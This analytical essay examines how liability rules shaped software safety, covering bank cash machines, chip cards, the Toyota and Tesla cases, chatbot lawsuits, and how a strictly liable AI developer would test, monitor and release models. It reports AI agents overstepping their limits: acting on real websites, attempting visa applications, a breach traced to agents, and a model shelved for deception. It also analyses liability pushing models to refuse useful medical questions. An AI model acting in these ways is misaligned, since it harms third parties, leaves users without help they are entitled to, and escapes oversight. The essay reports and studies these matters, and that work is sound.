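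Certification makes the most sense for software that controls a dangerous machine and changes rarely. Medical device makers already use a standard, IEC 62304, that sorts software into three classes by the harm it could do. The software that limits an infusion pump's dose should meet something like level A, the strictest level in the aviation software standard DO-178C, but the software that displays the hospital's logo doesn't need to.

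For a payroll program, full certification would cost far more than the errors it prevented. A short code would be more realistic. It could require the vendor to run every release against official tax examples and to tell all its customers about any known bug that changes a total. The rule about telling customers would have covered both Timberline and Landmark. For security software that runs in the kernel, the code could require the vendor to test on real computers and release in stages. An inspector could confirm both from the vendor's records, and a court could use the same records to decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless.

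An engineer's personal signature suits custom software written for a single client, such as a program that calculates loads for one bridge, because the engineer knows what the program is for and can check its results another way. Structural engineers who use commercial software already take responsibility for the designs they seal, whoever wrote the program.

AI models fit DO-178C badly. A developer can't link a requirement such as "never recommend a fatal dose" to particular lines of code, because the behaviour comes from training. Measuring which code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because a neural network runs nearly the same instructions for every question. A handful of questions could exercise all of its code and reveal almost nothing about its other answers. But a hospital could put ordinary software between the model and the pump to reject any dose above a fixed limit, and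 the manufacturer could certify that software to the highest level without understanding the model.

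## What did companies change when they had to pay for software failures?

Few software companies have a standard like DO-178C to follow, so most learn what a failure costs when a customer, a regulator or a court makes them pay for it. The best records of what they did next come from cases involving bank cards, cars and chatbots.

### Cash machines in America and Britain

Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* reports that American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the claim was an attempted fraud. This rule, which is close to strict liability, followed *Judd v. Citibank*, in which a judge sided with Dorothy Judd, a customer who denied making several withdrawals. British banks could simply reject a customer's complaint.

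False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, though British bankers thought a refund rule would bring a huge number of them. Banks in riskier places such as New York and Los Angeles used cameras at their cash machines to settle disputes.

British banks spent more on security, but not on the kind customers needed. They bought hardware security modules, which are locked computers that handle PINs so that a bank's own programmers never see them. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson found that only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had installed a module by late 1990. He concluded that British banks wanted the modules mainly so they could cite them when fighting claims.

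The modules did little to stop the frauds that happened, most of which came from mistakes in building and running the systems or from theft by staff. Turning complaints away made both problems worse. Dishonest employees knew that nobody was likely to catch them, and without central records of complaints a bank couldn't see a pattern. One British bank had a police constable prosecuted after he complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. The trial revealed that the bank had no quality assurance function, changed its live code as often as twice a week, and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court convicted him anyway, and he cleared his name only on appeal.

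Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks. He relied on interviews with criminals and former bank staff, victims' statements and published work, not on matched fraud statistics from the two countries. The banks' own figures were unreliable. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily withdrawals. The official estimate later rose to one in 34,000 under pressure from the lawsuits, and Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000.

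The explanation also came after the difference in spending was known. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that the lower American spending still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that weak liability had made British banks lazy. The mechanism is still plausible, because a bank that has to refund each disputed withdrawal has a record of the failure and a reason to investigate it. By 2016 the two countries' rules had moved closer, and a British victim's refund depended on whether they had been grossly negligent. But Becker, Hutchings and colleagues (2016), in *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement*, still found much stronger protection in America.

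### The 2015 shift to chip cards

In 2011 and 2012, American card networks announced that from 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would pay for in-person fraud on a chip card, rather than the bank that issued the card. The chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the data can't easily reuse it. The bank would still pay if both it and the shop had the technology, or if neither did. Nobody had to prove that the shop or the bank had been careless. Petrol stations got about five more years before the rule applied to them.

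Shops and banks adopted chip cards quickly. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that chips handled under 5% of in-person spending on ordinary credit and debit cards in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022.

The effect on fraud is harder to measure. Visa (2019) reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at shops that had finished upgrading and by 62% at all American shops. The figure for all shops is the better measure, because criminals with copied cards would have moved to shops that still used the magnetic stripe.

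Hayashi's figures for debit cards are much less encouraging. The table shows counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person spending. The 2023 figures come from her update for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The first group of networks traditionally identified customers by signature. The second grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally asks for a PIN.

| Year | Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | Networks descended from cash machines |
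|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $9.00 | $3.20 |
| 2017 | $6.60 | $4.40 |
| 2021 | $9.10 | $1.70 |
| 2023 | $8.00 | $2.20 |

Visa counted dollars lost to fraud on its own credit and debit cards and stopped in early 2019, while Hayashi covers only debit cards, estimates part of the spending data, and continues to 2023. Both sources could be right if much of the improvement was on credit cards or if fraud later rose again. Criminals might, for example, have increased it by making counterfeit cards with deliberately broken chips, which make the terminal read the magnetic stripe instead.

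Many other countries combined the chip with a PIN, but Visa and Mastercard cards in America used a signature, which the networks stopped requiring in 2018. On those networks, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000 spent. Shops had no say in whether a card needed a PIN, yet in 2021 they bore more of the in-person fraud losses on these networks than the issuing banks.

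Fraud also grew where the new rule didn't apply. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip can't explain all of that rise. According to ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), from a trade group for small banks, total debit card fraud rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to about $17.60 in 2023.

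Shops installed the chip terminals that let them avoid losses from counterfeit cards. Once a shop had one, it gained little from doing anything more about counterfeits. Dempsey's safe harbour for software vendors could likewise give them little reason to go beyond the listed practices. It would probably spread those practices fast, but its value would depend on whether they were the right ones.

### Bookout v. Toyota

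A 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota under Oklahoma's strict product liability law. They said the throttle software caused the crash, which Toyota blamed on Bookout.

NASA engineers examined Toyota's software for the government in 2010 and 2011. They didn't find a cause of sudden acceleration, but they didn't rule one out. Michael Barr, an expert for people suing Toyota, had much longer to review the source code. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how he led a team of seven engineers who started in January 2012 and worked in a secure room in Maryland for about 18 months.

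*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* (Barr, 2013) focused on one of the 24 tasks that ran concurrently on the car's main processor. This task, called "Task X" at trial, both set the throttle and contained most of the safety checks that should have detected a stuck throttle. A single corrupted bit of memory could stop it. In one vehicle test, the car accelerated from 68 to more than 90 miles per hour after the task stopped, and no safety check intervened for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, one check worked only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

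The team also found reasons to expect further bugs:

- The code broke an industry set of safe-programming rules more than 80,000 times.
- It contained 67 functions so complex that engineers would call them untestable.
- Toyota had no bug-tracking system.
- Toyota had never seen the source code for the second processor, which was supposed to check the first, because its supplier Denso kept it.

Philip Koopman, the other software expert for the plaintiffs, objected that the program had more than 10,000 variables that any part of it could change. He testified that five or ten would be acceptable (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

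Barr proposed an alternative design that cost nothing per car. If the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing, the second processor would restart the first. The driver would barely notice the restart at speed. The second processor had room for the extra instructions and already received the signals it needed. An engineer could have added this check without knowing where any bug was, so it avoids the hindsight problem. It is also the kind of fault tolerance Choi would require. Toyota also used better designs in other cars. The cheaper 2005 Corolla had a memory check that the Camry lacked, and the 2005 Prius was better at detecting dead tasks.

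More road testing would probably not have found the problem. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, notes that Toyota tested its cars for about 35 million miles and its software modules for 11 million hours. But the roughly 430,000 Camrys produced in one year, each driven an hour a day, run for about 157 million hours a year in total. If a chip suffers 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, those cars would have about 31 such faults a year. No test fleet is large enough to encounter them all, so a carmaker has to design for them.

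The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's estate in October 2013, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Barr admitted that he couldn't identify the exact defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. Another engineer who studied the trial materials has disputed the Task X theory, and Toyota continued to deny that its software was at fault.

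#### What Toyota changed

Toyota's best-known software change came years before the verdict, and before Barr's team had seen the code. In late 2009, after a crash near San Diego killed four people in a Lexus, Toyota widened a recall over floor mats that could trap the accelerator. It also announced brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, and added it to new models from 2010. In December 2012, Toyota agreed to a $1.6 billion settlement, mainly over the cars' lost value, which extended brake override to some existing models. Toyota had announced no fix for the 2005 Camry by September 2014, according to Koopman.

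The largest payment to the government, $1.2 billion from Toyota in March 2014, was for misleading the public about floor mats and sticky pedals and was unrelated to the throttle software. Toyota said it had made fundamental changes to its structure and safety controls since that investigation began four years earlier. It is unclear whether these changes affected how its programmers worked.

Liability may well have encouraged Toyota to adopt brake override, but by late 2009 the company also faced recalls, regulators and frightened customers. The $3 million Bookout verdict came too late to explain this design change. It did contribute to settlements in hundreds of other cases, but those settlements also kept other juries and engineers from hearing the evidence. Bookout was the only case about this software to have reached a verdict by then.

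### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, while Autopilot steered. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

The plaintiffs relied on strict liability for a defective design and inadequate warnings. Florida doesn't require proof of an alternative design, but they had one: Tesla could have stopped drivers from switching on Autopilot anywhere other than the motorways with no cross traffic that it was mainly built for. Federal accident investigators had recommended limits of that kind in 2017. Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer.

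In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault on McGee and one-third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has said it will appeal, so it may never pay the full amount.

Tesla made its main safety change 20 months before the verdict. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more warnings and stricter checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. In April 2024, the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate because crashes had continued.

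In January 2026, after the verdict, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. The verdict may have contributed, but a California judge had ruled in December 2025 that the name was misleading, and the state was threatening to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars there. Tesla also wanted drivers to subscribe to a more expensive system.

### Chatbots and children

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Her claims included strict product liability. In May 2025, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design and let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier. In January 2026, both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

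Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, claiming strict liability for a defective design and missing warnings, as well as negligence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch the model before a rival. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

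Both companies changed their products repeatedly while these cases were pending.

| Date | Company | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Suicide helpline pop-ups, reminders after an hour of use | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for under-18s | Two Texas families sued, and the state opened an investigation |
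| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity reports for parents | Garcia's case was awaiting its first major ruling |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts when a teenager seems at risk | The Raines had sued in August, and a federal inquiry began in September |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A model update for conversations about mental health | California had just passed a law on companion chatbots |
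| November 2025 | Character.AI | A ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Senators had proposed such a ban in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | A system that estimates users' ages and restricts likely minors | California's law had just taken effect |

Most of these changes control who can use the chatbot, for how long, and who gets a warning. In October 2025, OpenAI went further and retrained the model with help from more than 170 clinicians, reporting 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. It also added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its pre-release tests. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that a developer could miss by testing only short exchanges.

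OpenAI chose the standard and measured its own progress, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous conversations the update prevented. The improvements also target the particular harm alleged in the lawsuits. The Conversation reports that Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and so led to her death. A helpline pop-up or a parental alert would do little about a wrong medical answer.

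### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to the company's high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it expected to complete the sale by the end of November or early December, and would close the platform if it received no suitable bid.

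The lawsuits clearly contributed to the bankruptcy reported in Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). But the company also said in its filing that AI entertainment is expensive to develop, and its own ban on chats for teenagers may have driven users away. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have survived without the suits, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that liability destroys AI companies.

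The bankruptcy also illustrates the judgment-proof problem. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid injury claims usually share what is left after secured lenders are paid. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's technology and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). That sum would cover less than a tenth of the damages in the Tesla case. Families who sue now may have to depend on insurance or on a claim against a richer company such as Google, and if the platform closes, liability will not improve its design.

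### The social-media verdicts

The first juries to decide whether social media apps harm children by design reached verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said that features such as endless scrolling had kept her on Instagram and YouTube from childhood and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta was to pay 70% of the total. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law.

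Neither verdict rested on strict liability. The judge in Los Angeles had rejected the product liability claims in 2023, unlike Judge Gonzalez Rogers in the similar federal cases, and let the case continue on negligence grounds. The plaintiff still won, so a jury can examine an app's design even if the court hasn't called the app a product.

Meta had already introduced special accounts for teenagers in September 2024. These limit who can message a teenager and mute notifications at night, but they kept the endless feed at issue in the lawsuit. Meta was then facing suits from more than 40 states and a child-safety bill in Congress. The New Mexico verdict was by far the larger of the two, but its $375 million is under 1% of what Meta earns in a year. An order to change the feed would be a more serious threat.

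### Did liability cause the changes?

Toyota, Tesla, Meta and both chatbot companies made important changes before any jury ruled against them. Damages can't have caused those changes, though the fear of damages could have. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, attract reporters and prompt politicians to act, often within weeks. Character.AI's response in the week that Garcia sued is strong evidence that her suit affected the timing, but we don't know from this what the company would have done if a newspaper had published the same story and nobody had been able to sue.

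To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar companies that faced the same publicity under different liability rules. The bank comparison comes closest, but it lacks good fraud figures. The chip card shift has good figures and a fixed date, and it clearly shows that a change in liability made companies buy new equipment. But every American shop faced the new rule, so researchers had no comparison group when fraud later rose. The other cases drew attention because somebody died, and they leave out companies that improved their testing and never appeared in court.

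Companies have mostly started by changing warnings and access. A pop-up or an age limit takes days or months to add, is easy for a jury to understand, and leaves the rest of the product unchanged. Character.AI's ban on chats for teenagers also fits Shavell's prediction that a liable company will both take more care and do less of the risky activity. The ban may have been the safest choice for teenagers, but it did not change the chatbot for adults.

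Companies made the deeper changes when engineers could identify what was wrong. Toyota could make the brake pedal override the throttle, and OpenAI could test long conversations. CrowdStrike promised staged releases within days of its 2024 outage, three months before Delta sued, because sending one file to every customer at once had been an obvious mistake. Engineers can learn much less from a verdict like the one against Meta and YouTube, because they can't tell from $6 million in damages which feature to change or how to test a safer one.

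## How would an AI developer build and test differently?

No company has yet developed an AI model under a rule that made it pay for all the harm the model caused. Predictions about how a company would respond to such a rule come mostly from economic models and other industries, although developers already take some of the predicted precautions for other reasons.

Suppose a developer starts work on a new model in 2027. Hospitals will use it as an agent that prepares drug orders, and software companies will use it to write code. A new law makes the developer pay for injuries and for damage to other people's computer systems, whether or not the developer was careless. The law applies during testing as well as after release, and no contract can limit the damages. The developer therefore saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents. The costs and probabilities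 for this developer are invented, but the incidents and research results are real.

### Safer components

The hospital agent needs a lot of ordinary code around the model, including a sandbox to contain it, a check on which records it may open, and a fixed limit on each dose. A bug in any of these could lead to large claims, so liability would make better versions worth paying for.

Formal verification used to cost too much for most such code. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, verifying it would cost $6 million, or about $690 a line. At that rate, verifying 300 lines of code that enforce a dose limit would cost about $200,000, and verifying a million-line sandbox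 would cost about $690 million.

AI has made some kinds of proof much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. OSS-Fuzz tests programs by "fuzzing", running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and recording any crashes.

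OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software turned each existing fuzz test into a formal statement that the test would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of that statement for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V chips and run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction.

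A proof covers far more cases than fuzzing can. An input of only 16 bytes has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a fuzzer that tried a million a second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹³ of them. While working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

However, the proofs rule out only crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs. A library that read a dose of 5.0 milligrams as 50 could still pass, because it wouldn't crash. To rule out wrong answers, someone has to define the right answer formally. Claude could do this kind of proof for a data compression routine in the Linux kernel because a published standard defines the correct format.

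Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. He asked a Claude model to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. The limit they describe is real, though their employer sells verification services, which gives them an interest in the difficulty of specifications.

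Nobody can write an adequate specification for a model's behaviour. Whether a dose is safe, for example, depends on the patient's weight, kidney function, other medicines and need for the drug. Engineers could verify the code that runs the neural network, but this would show only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly. Strict liability would therefore probably lead the developer to rely more on verified checks outside the model, such as the dose limit.

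### Tests before release

The developer also has to decide whether its agents may use the live internet during tests. Building copies of real websites costs money, and an agent may behave differently on a copy. If live tests carry a 2% chance a year of an incident that does $200 million of damage, the expected damages are $4 million, so it would be worth spending $3 million on copies. If an escaped agent would do only $5 million of damage, the expected damages fall to $100,000 and the developer would stay on the live internet. (Punitive damages for near misses would change that.)

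A strictly liable developer would have reason to monitor its tests as well as contain them, because it would pay for every extra day of damage. OpenAI took nearly a week to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. An alarm on outgoing traffic would be one of the cheapest precautions.

Deeper red-teaming is harder to price. Suppose hospitals will ask the model 50 million questions about drugs each year, and it will give a dangerous answer to one in a million. If one dangerous answer in five injures a patient, and each injury costs $1 million in damages, the developer can expect ten injuries and $10 million in damages a year. To be fairly sure of seeing an error that rare, the developer needs about three million test questions, which cost only $150,000 at five cents each.

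Checking the answers costs much more. Paying a pharmacist $5 per answer would cost $15 million, more than a year's damages. If a second model screened the answers and sent 1% of them to the pharmacist, the pharmacist would cost $150,000. Liability would therefore reward cheaper ways of judging answers more than it would reward longer tests. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and random questions reveal little about what a determined attacker could do. The developer would still need to pay people to look for ways to trick the model.

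### Staged release

Suppose the hospitals place a million orders a day, and the developer notices a fault after five injuries and needs two more days to withdraw the model. The table shows how many patients the fault would injure in total.

| The fault injures | Release to all hospitals at once | Release to 1% of orders first |
|---|---|---|
| One patient per 1,000 orders | About 2,000 | 25 |
| One patient per 100,000 orders | 25 | 5 |

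Staged release is extremely valuable for common faults like the one in CrowdStrike's update. For the rarer fault, it would prevent 20 injuries, but only if the developer waited the 50 days needed to see the first five. Even under strict liability, the developer would probably widen the release long before then, so a short trial can't replace testing for rare errors.

### Logs, monitoring and retirement

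Keeping logs doesn't help unless someone reads them. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to complete State Department visa applications, and that Anthropic seems to have found out only while going back through its logs.

Strict liability can encourage or discourage monitoring, depending on how often victims can trace an attack to the developer. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's system and does $100,000 of damage if the developer stops it on the first day, or $1 million if it continues for a month. A developer that monitors its agents and tells the victim pays $100,000. One that doesn't monitor pays $1 million if the victim traces the attack. If half of victims can do so, the expected cost of not monitoring is $500,000, so monitoring is worth up to $400,000 per intrusion. If only one in twenty can, that expected cost falls to $50,000, and monitoring would double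 it. The White House's October order covers only incidents that companies know about, so it can't replace a duty to monitor.

When monitoring finds a fault in a hosted model, the developer can switch every customer back to an earlier version within minutes if it has kept that version ready to run. Strict liability would justify paying for the spare computers this requires. It would also give the developer a reason to move customers quickly to each corrected version, though a customer such as a hospital would rather keep the version it has tested.

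A liable developer would also retire an old model earlier, because it earns less each year but can still injure people. If 500 hospitals each had to spend $40,000 on testing the replacement, they would pay $20 million in total, and the developer would pay none of it. But some hospitals would switch to a rival that supported its models for longer.

The developer should also keep a copy of the retired model so that experts can rerun the prompt that led to a harmful answer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and costs several hundred dollars a year to store. Logs of hospital conversations take up more space, and keeping them for years is risky because they contain private medical information.

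### Changes that developers made without strict liability

Developers have already adopted some costly precautions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A few weeks earlier, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

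No strict liability rule required either decision. Both companies were worried about regulators, customers and their reputations, and OpenAI had just had the Hugging Face incident. Negligence law may also have mattered, because releasing a model after it failed an internal test would give a plaintiff strong evidence.

The senators who want AI companies to pay for damage caused by rogue agents argue that liability would strengthen the incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360. Liability might lead Anthropic to keep internet access off for longer. The company can restore access whenever it likes, but under strict liability it would have to weigh the expected damages against the convenience. The effect would probably be larger on a developer that cared less about its reputation, provided it could pay the damages.

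Liability might not change a decision like OpenAI's. If shelving a model would cost $300 million in lost sales and prevent $100 million in expected damages, a company that considered only those two amounts would release it. OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard than liability would have required, but we can't tell, because nobody outside the company knows how much harm the model would have done or how much the delay cost.

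### Refusals and withdrawal

Some responses to liability would make the product worse. Suppose users ask a model 20,000 borderline medical questions. If it answers them all, two people are injured, at a total cost of $2 million, and the other answers are worth an average of $200 each to users, or about $4 million in total. Answering therefore produces a net benefit of about $2 million. But the developer earns only two cents per answer, and users who get no answer can't sue. Refusing all 20,000 questions would cost the developer $400 and save it $2 million in liability, so it has a reason to refuse, much as doctors practice defensive medicine to avoid lawsuits.

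Competition would limit this behaviour somewhat, because users notice a refusal immediately but can rarely see how well a developer tested its model. A hospital could also demand a maximum refusal rate on a set of harmless questions. But if every developer faces the same liability, all the models may refuse the same questions, or the useful ones may cost a lot more.

Warnings may not protect developers from liability. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German court's ruling in June that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defences that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google could respond by making the summaries more accurate, but for questions about named people it might be cheaper to show no summary.

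Liability may have led two carmakers to withdraw a product. BMW and Mercedes received approval in Germany in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both companies paused them in favour of systems that require the driver to watch. Kessler (2026) suggests in *The Real AI Fear* that the reason was liability, because courts would probably blame the carmaker for a crash involving the first kind of system and the driver for a crash involving the second. This is a columnist's guess, but the companies cited costs.

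An AI developer could do the same by turning an agent that places drug orders into one that suggests them for a nurse to approve. Patients will be safer if the nurse has time to check each order. But if she has to approve 300 an hour, errors will still get through and she will be blamed for them.

### Open weights and customers' businesses

Kahn warns that strict liability could also reduce open-source AI development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. No one has observed either effect yet, but both would make commercial sense.

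A company that publishes a model's weights usually earns nothing when someone uses them, so it can't add the expected damages to a price. It also can't monitor, update or recall copies that others have downloaded. Unless the law exempted it or shifted liability to the deployer, it would probably stop publishing its most capable models. Foreign developers with no American assets might keep publishing theirs, because American courts would struggle to collect damages from them, and American users could end up relying on those models.

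A liable developer would also think carefully before selling its model to a medical start-up, because it would have to pay for the start-up's mistakes without seeing how the start-up had tested its product. A start-up might pay the developer two cents an answer and charge a hospital twelve. If the developer sold directly to the hospital, it would control the tests and collect all twelve cents. That could improve safety, but it would leave fewer independent companies. The developer could instead keep the start-up as a customer and require proof of insurance and the right to audit its tests.

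### What would developers write down?

A liable developer also has to consider that plaintiffs may use its test reports against it. The best evidence of how companies respond to that risk comes from data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with hacked companies.

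In American law, attorney–client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and work-product immunity protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. A hacked company therefore often has its lawyers hire and supervise the technical investigators, to keep their findings out of court. Judges don't always accept this arrangement. In a 2020 case over a breach at the bank Capital One, the court ordered disclosure of an investigator's report, partly because dozens of technical employees had received it.

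In response, about half of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed normally told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they often removed recommendations, because if an investigator recommended nine improvements and the company made only three, a later plaintiff could point to the other six.

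When investigators give advice aloud instead of in writing, companies find it harder to learn from an attack. Spoken advice reaches few people and is lost when they leave. Technical staff also have no document to support a request for money. One investigator pointed out that he couldn't read 7,000 network addresses aloud to a client that needed to block them.

Legal risk disrupted testing before a breach much less than work after one. Courts rarely treat these tests as privileged, and the health insurer Premera failed to keep its earlier security audits out of a lawsuit. Most people in the study still thought companies had little reason to stop testing, because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. But some lawyers softened alarming language, and one left an assessment with terrible findings as a draft.

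If AI developers behaved in the same way, they would continue red-teaming, but the reports would become blander, and frank analysis after an accident might never be written down. The comparison is limited because interviews can't show how common a practice is, and a hacked company is usually a victim as well as a defendant. Few breaches lead to lawsuits, but a strictly liable developer would expect to be sued often, so it might be more secretive than the companies in the study.

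Companies also have other reasons to keep good records. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies' lawyers to argue in court that the companies spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them, which the lawyers would need documents to support. Such records help most when liability depends on how careful the company was. Under truly strict liability, they wouldn't defeat a claim for compensation, but they could still protect the company from punitive damages.

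One way to keep useful reports confidential is to run two investigations, one for the lawyers and another to find and fix the problem. *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider* (2025) found that courts had ordered companies to disclose consultants' material in nine of twelve cases since 2015. The companies that protected their material had separated the two kinds of work. But the lawyers in the earlier study generally thought a second investigation was too expensive, and the engineers' report could still end up in court.

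Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for work done in response to an incident. It would cover discussions among a company's engineers, and the company wouldn't lose it by sharing the findings with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to publish certain facts about the attack in a standard form. The privilege would not cover tests done before the incident, since there is little evidence that companies need it to keep testing.

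After an AI accident, the developer might have to disclose the model version, the relevant log and the measured failure rate, but could keep its engineers' discussion of the cause private. Lawmakers would need to define an incident narrowly. Otherwise, a company could treat the first user complaint as the start of an incident and hide everything it wrote afterwards, including a memo like Timberline's.

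### Would insurers set technical requirements?

In principle, an insurer that covers an AI developer's liability has a reason to inspect the developer's tests and charge less for safer models, but the record of cyber insurance is not very encouraging. Cyber insurers often send hacked customers to law firms, and the firms that depend most on this business were especially likely to avoid written reports. This leaves insurers without the information they need to judge which precautions work. One underwriter changed the company's whole approach after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, but admitted that the change came "from my understanding and not from real data".

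Insurance can also weaken the effect of liability on vendors. Many software vendors buy "errors and omissions" insurance, which pays if they are sued over a failure. Their customers buy cyber insurance, which pays for an attack regardless of whose software let the attacker in. The customer's insurer could sue the vendor to recover the money (known as subrogation), but this rarely happens.

A case against Accellion, which made file-transfer software, shows why. An insurer that had covered a customer's $2 million ransom payment and $375,000 in other costs sued Accellion to recover the money. Accellion argued that its contract limited its liability to the fees it had received, about $42,000. The two sides settled without either paying the other.

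Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, wants to make it practical for a customer's insurer to sue a software vendor, if a law first makes vendors liable. He would void contract terms that block these suits and would bar vendors from paying less because the victim was insured. He also suggests giving the insurer first claim on the damages.

Giving insurers first claim on damages would be unpopular with some victims. Suppose a hospital loses $10 million, its insurance pays $6 million, and a court orders the vendor to pay $5 million. Under the rule that many states follow, the hospital would first receive the $4 million it is still missing, and the insurer would get the remaining $1 million. If the insurer had first claim, it would take the full $5 million. Woods defends this by arguing that most software losses are financial and that insurers need a reason to sue. It would be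 much harder to defend if the victim were a patient injured by an AI agent.

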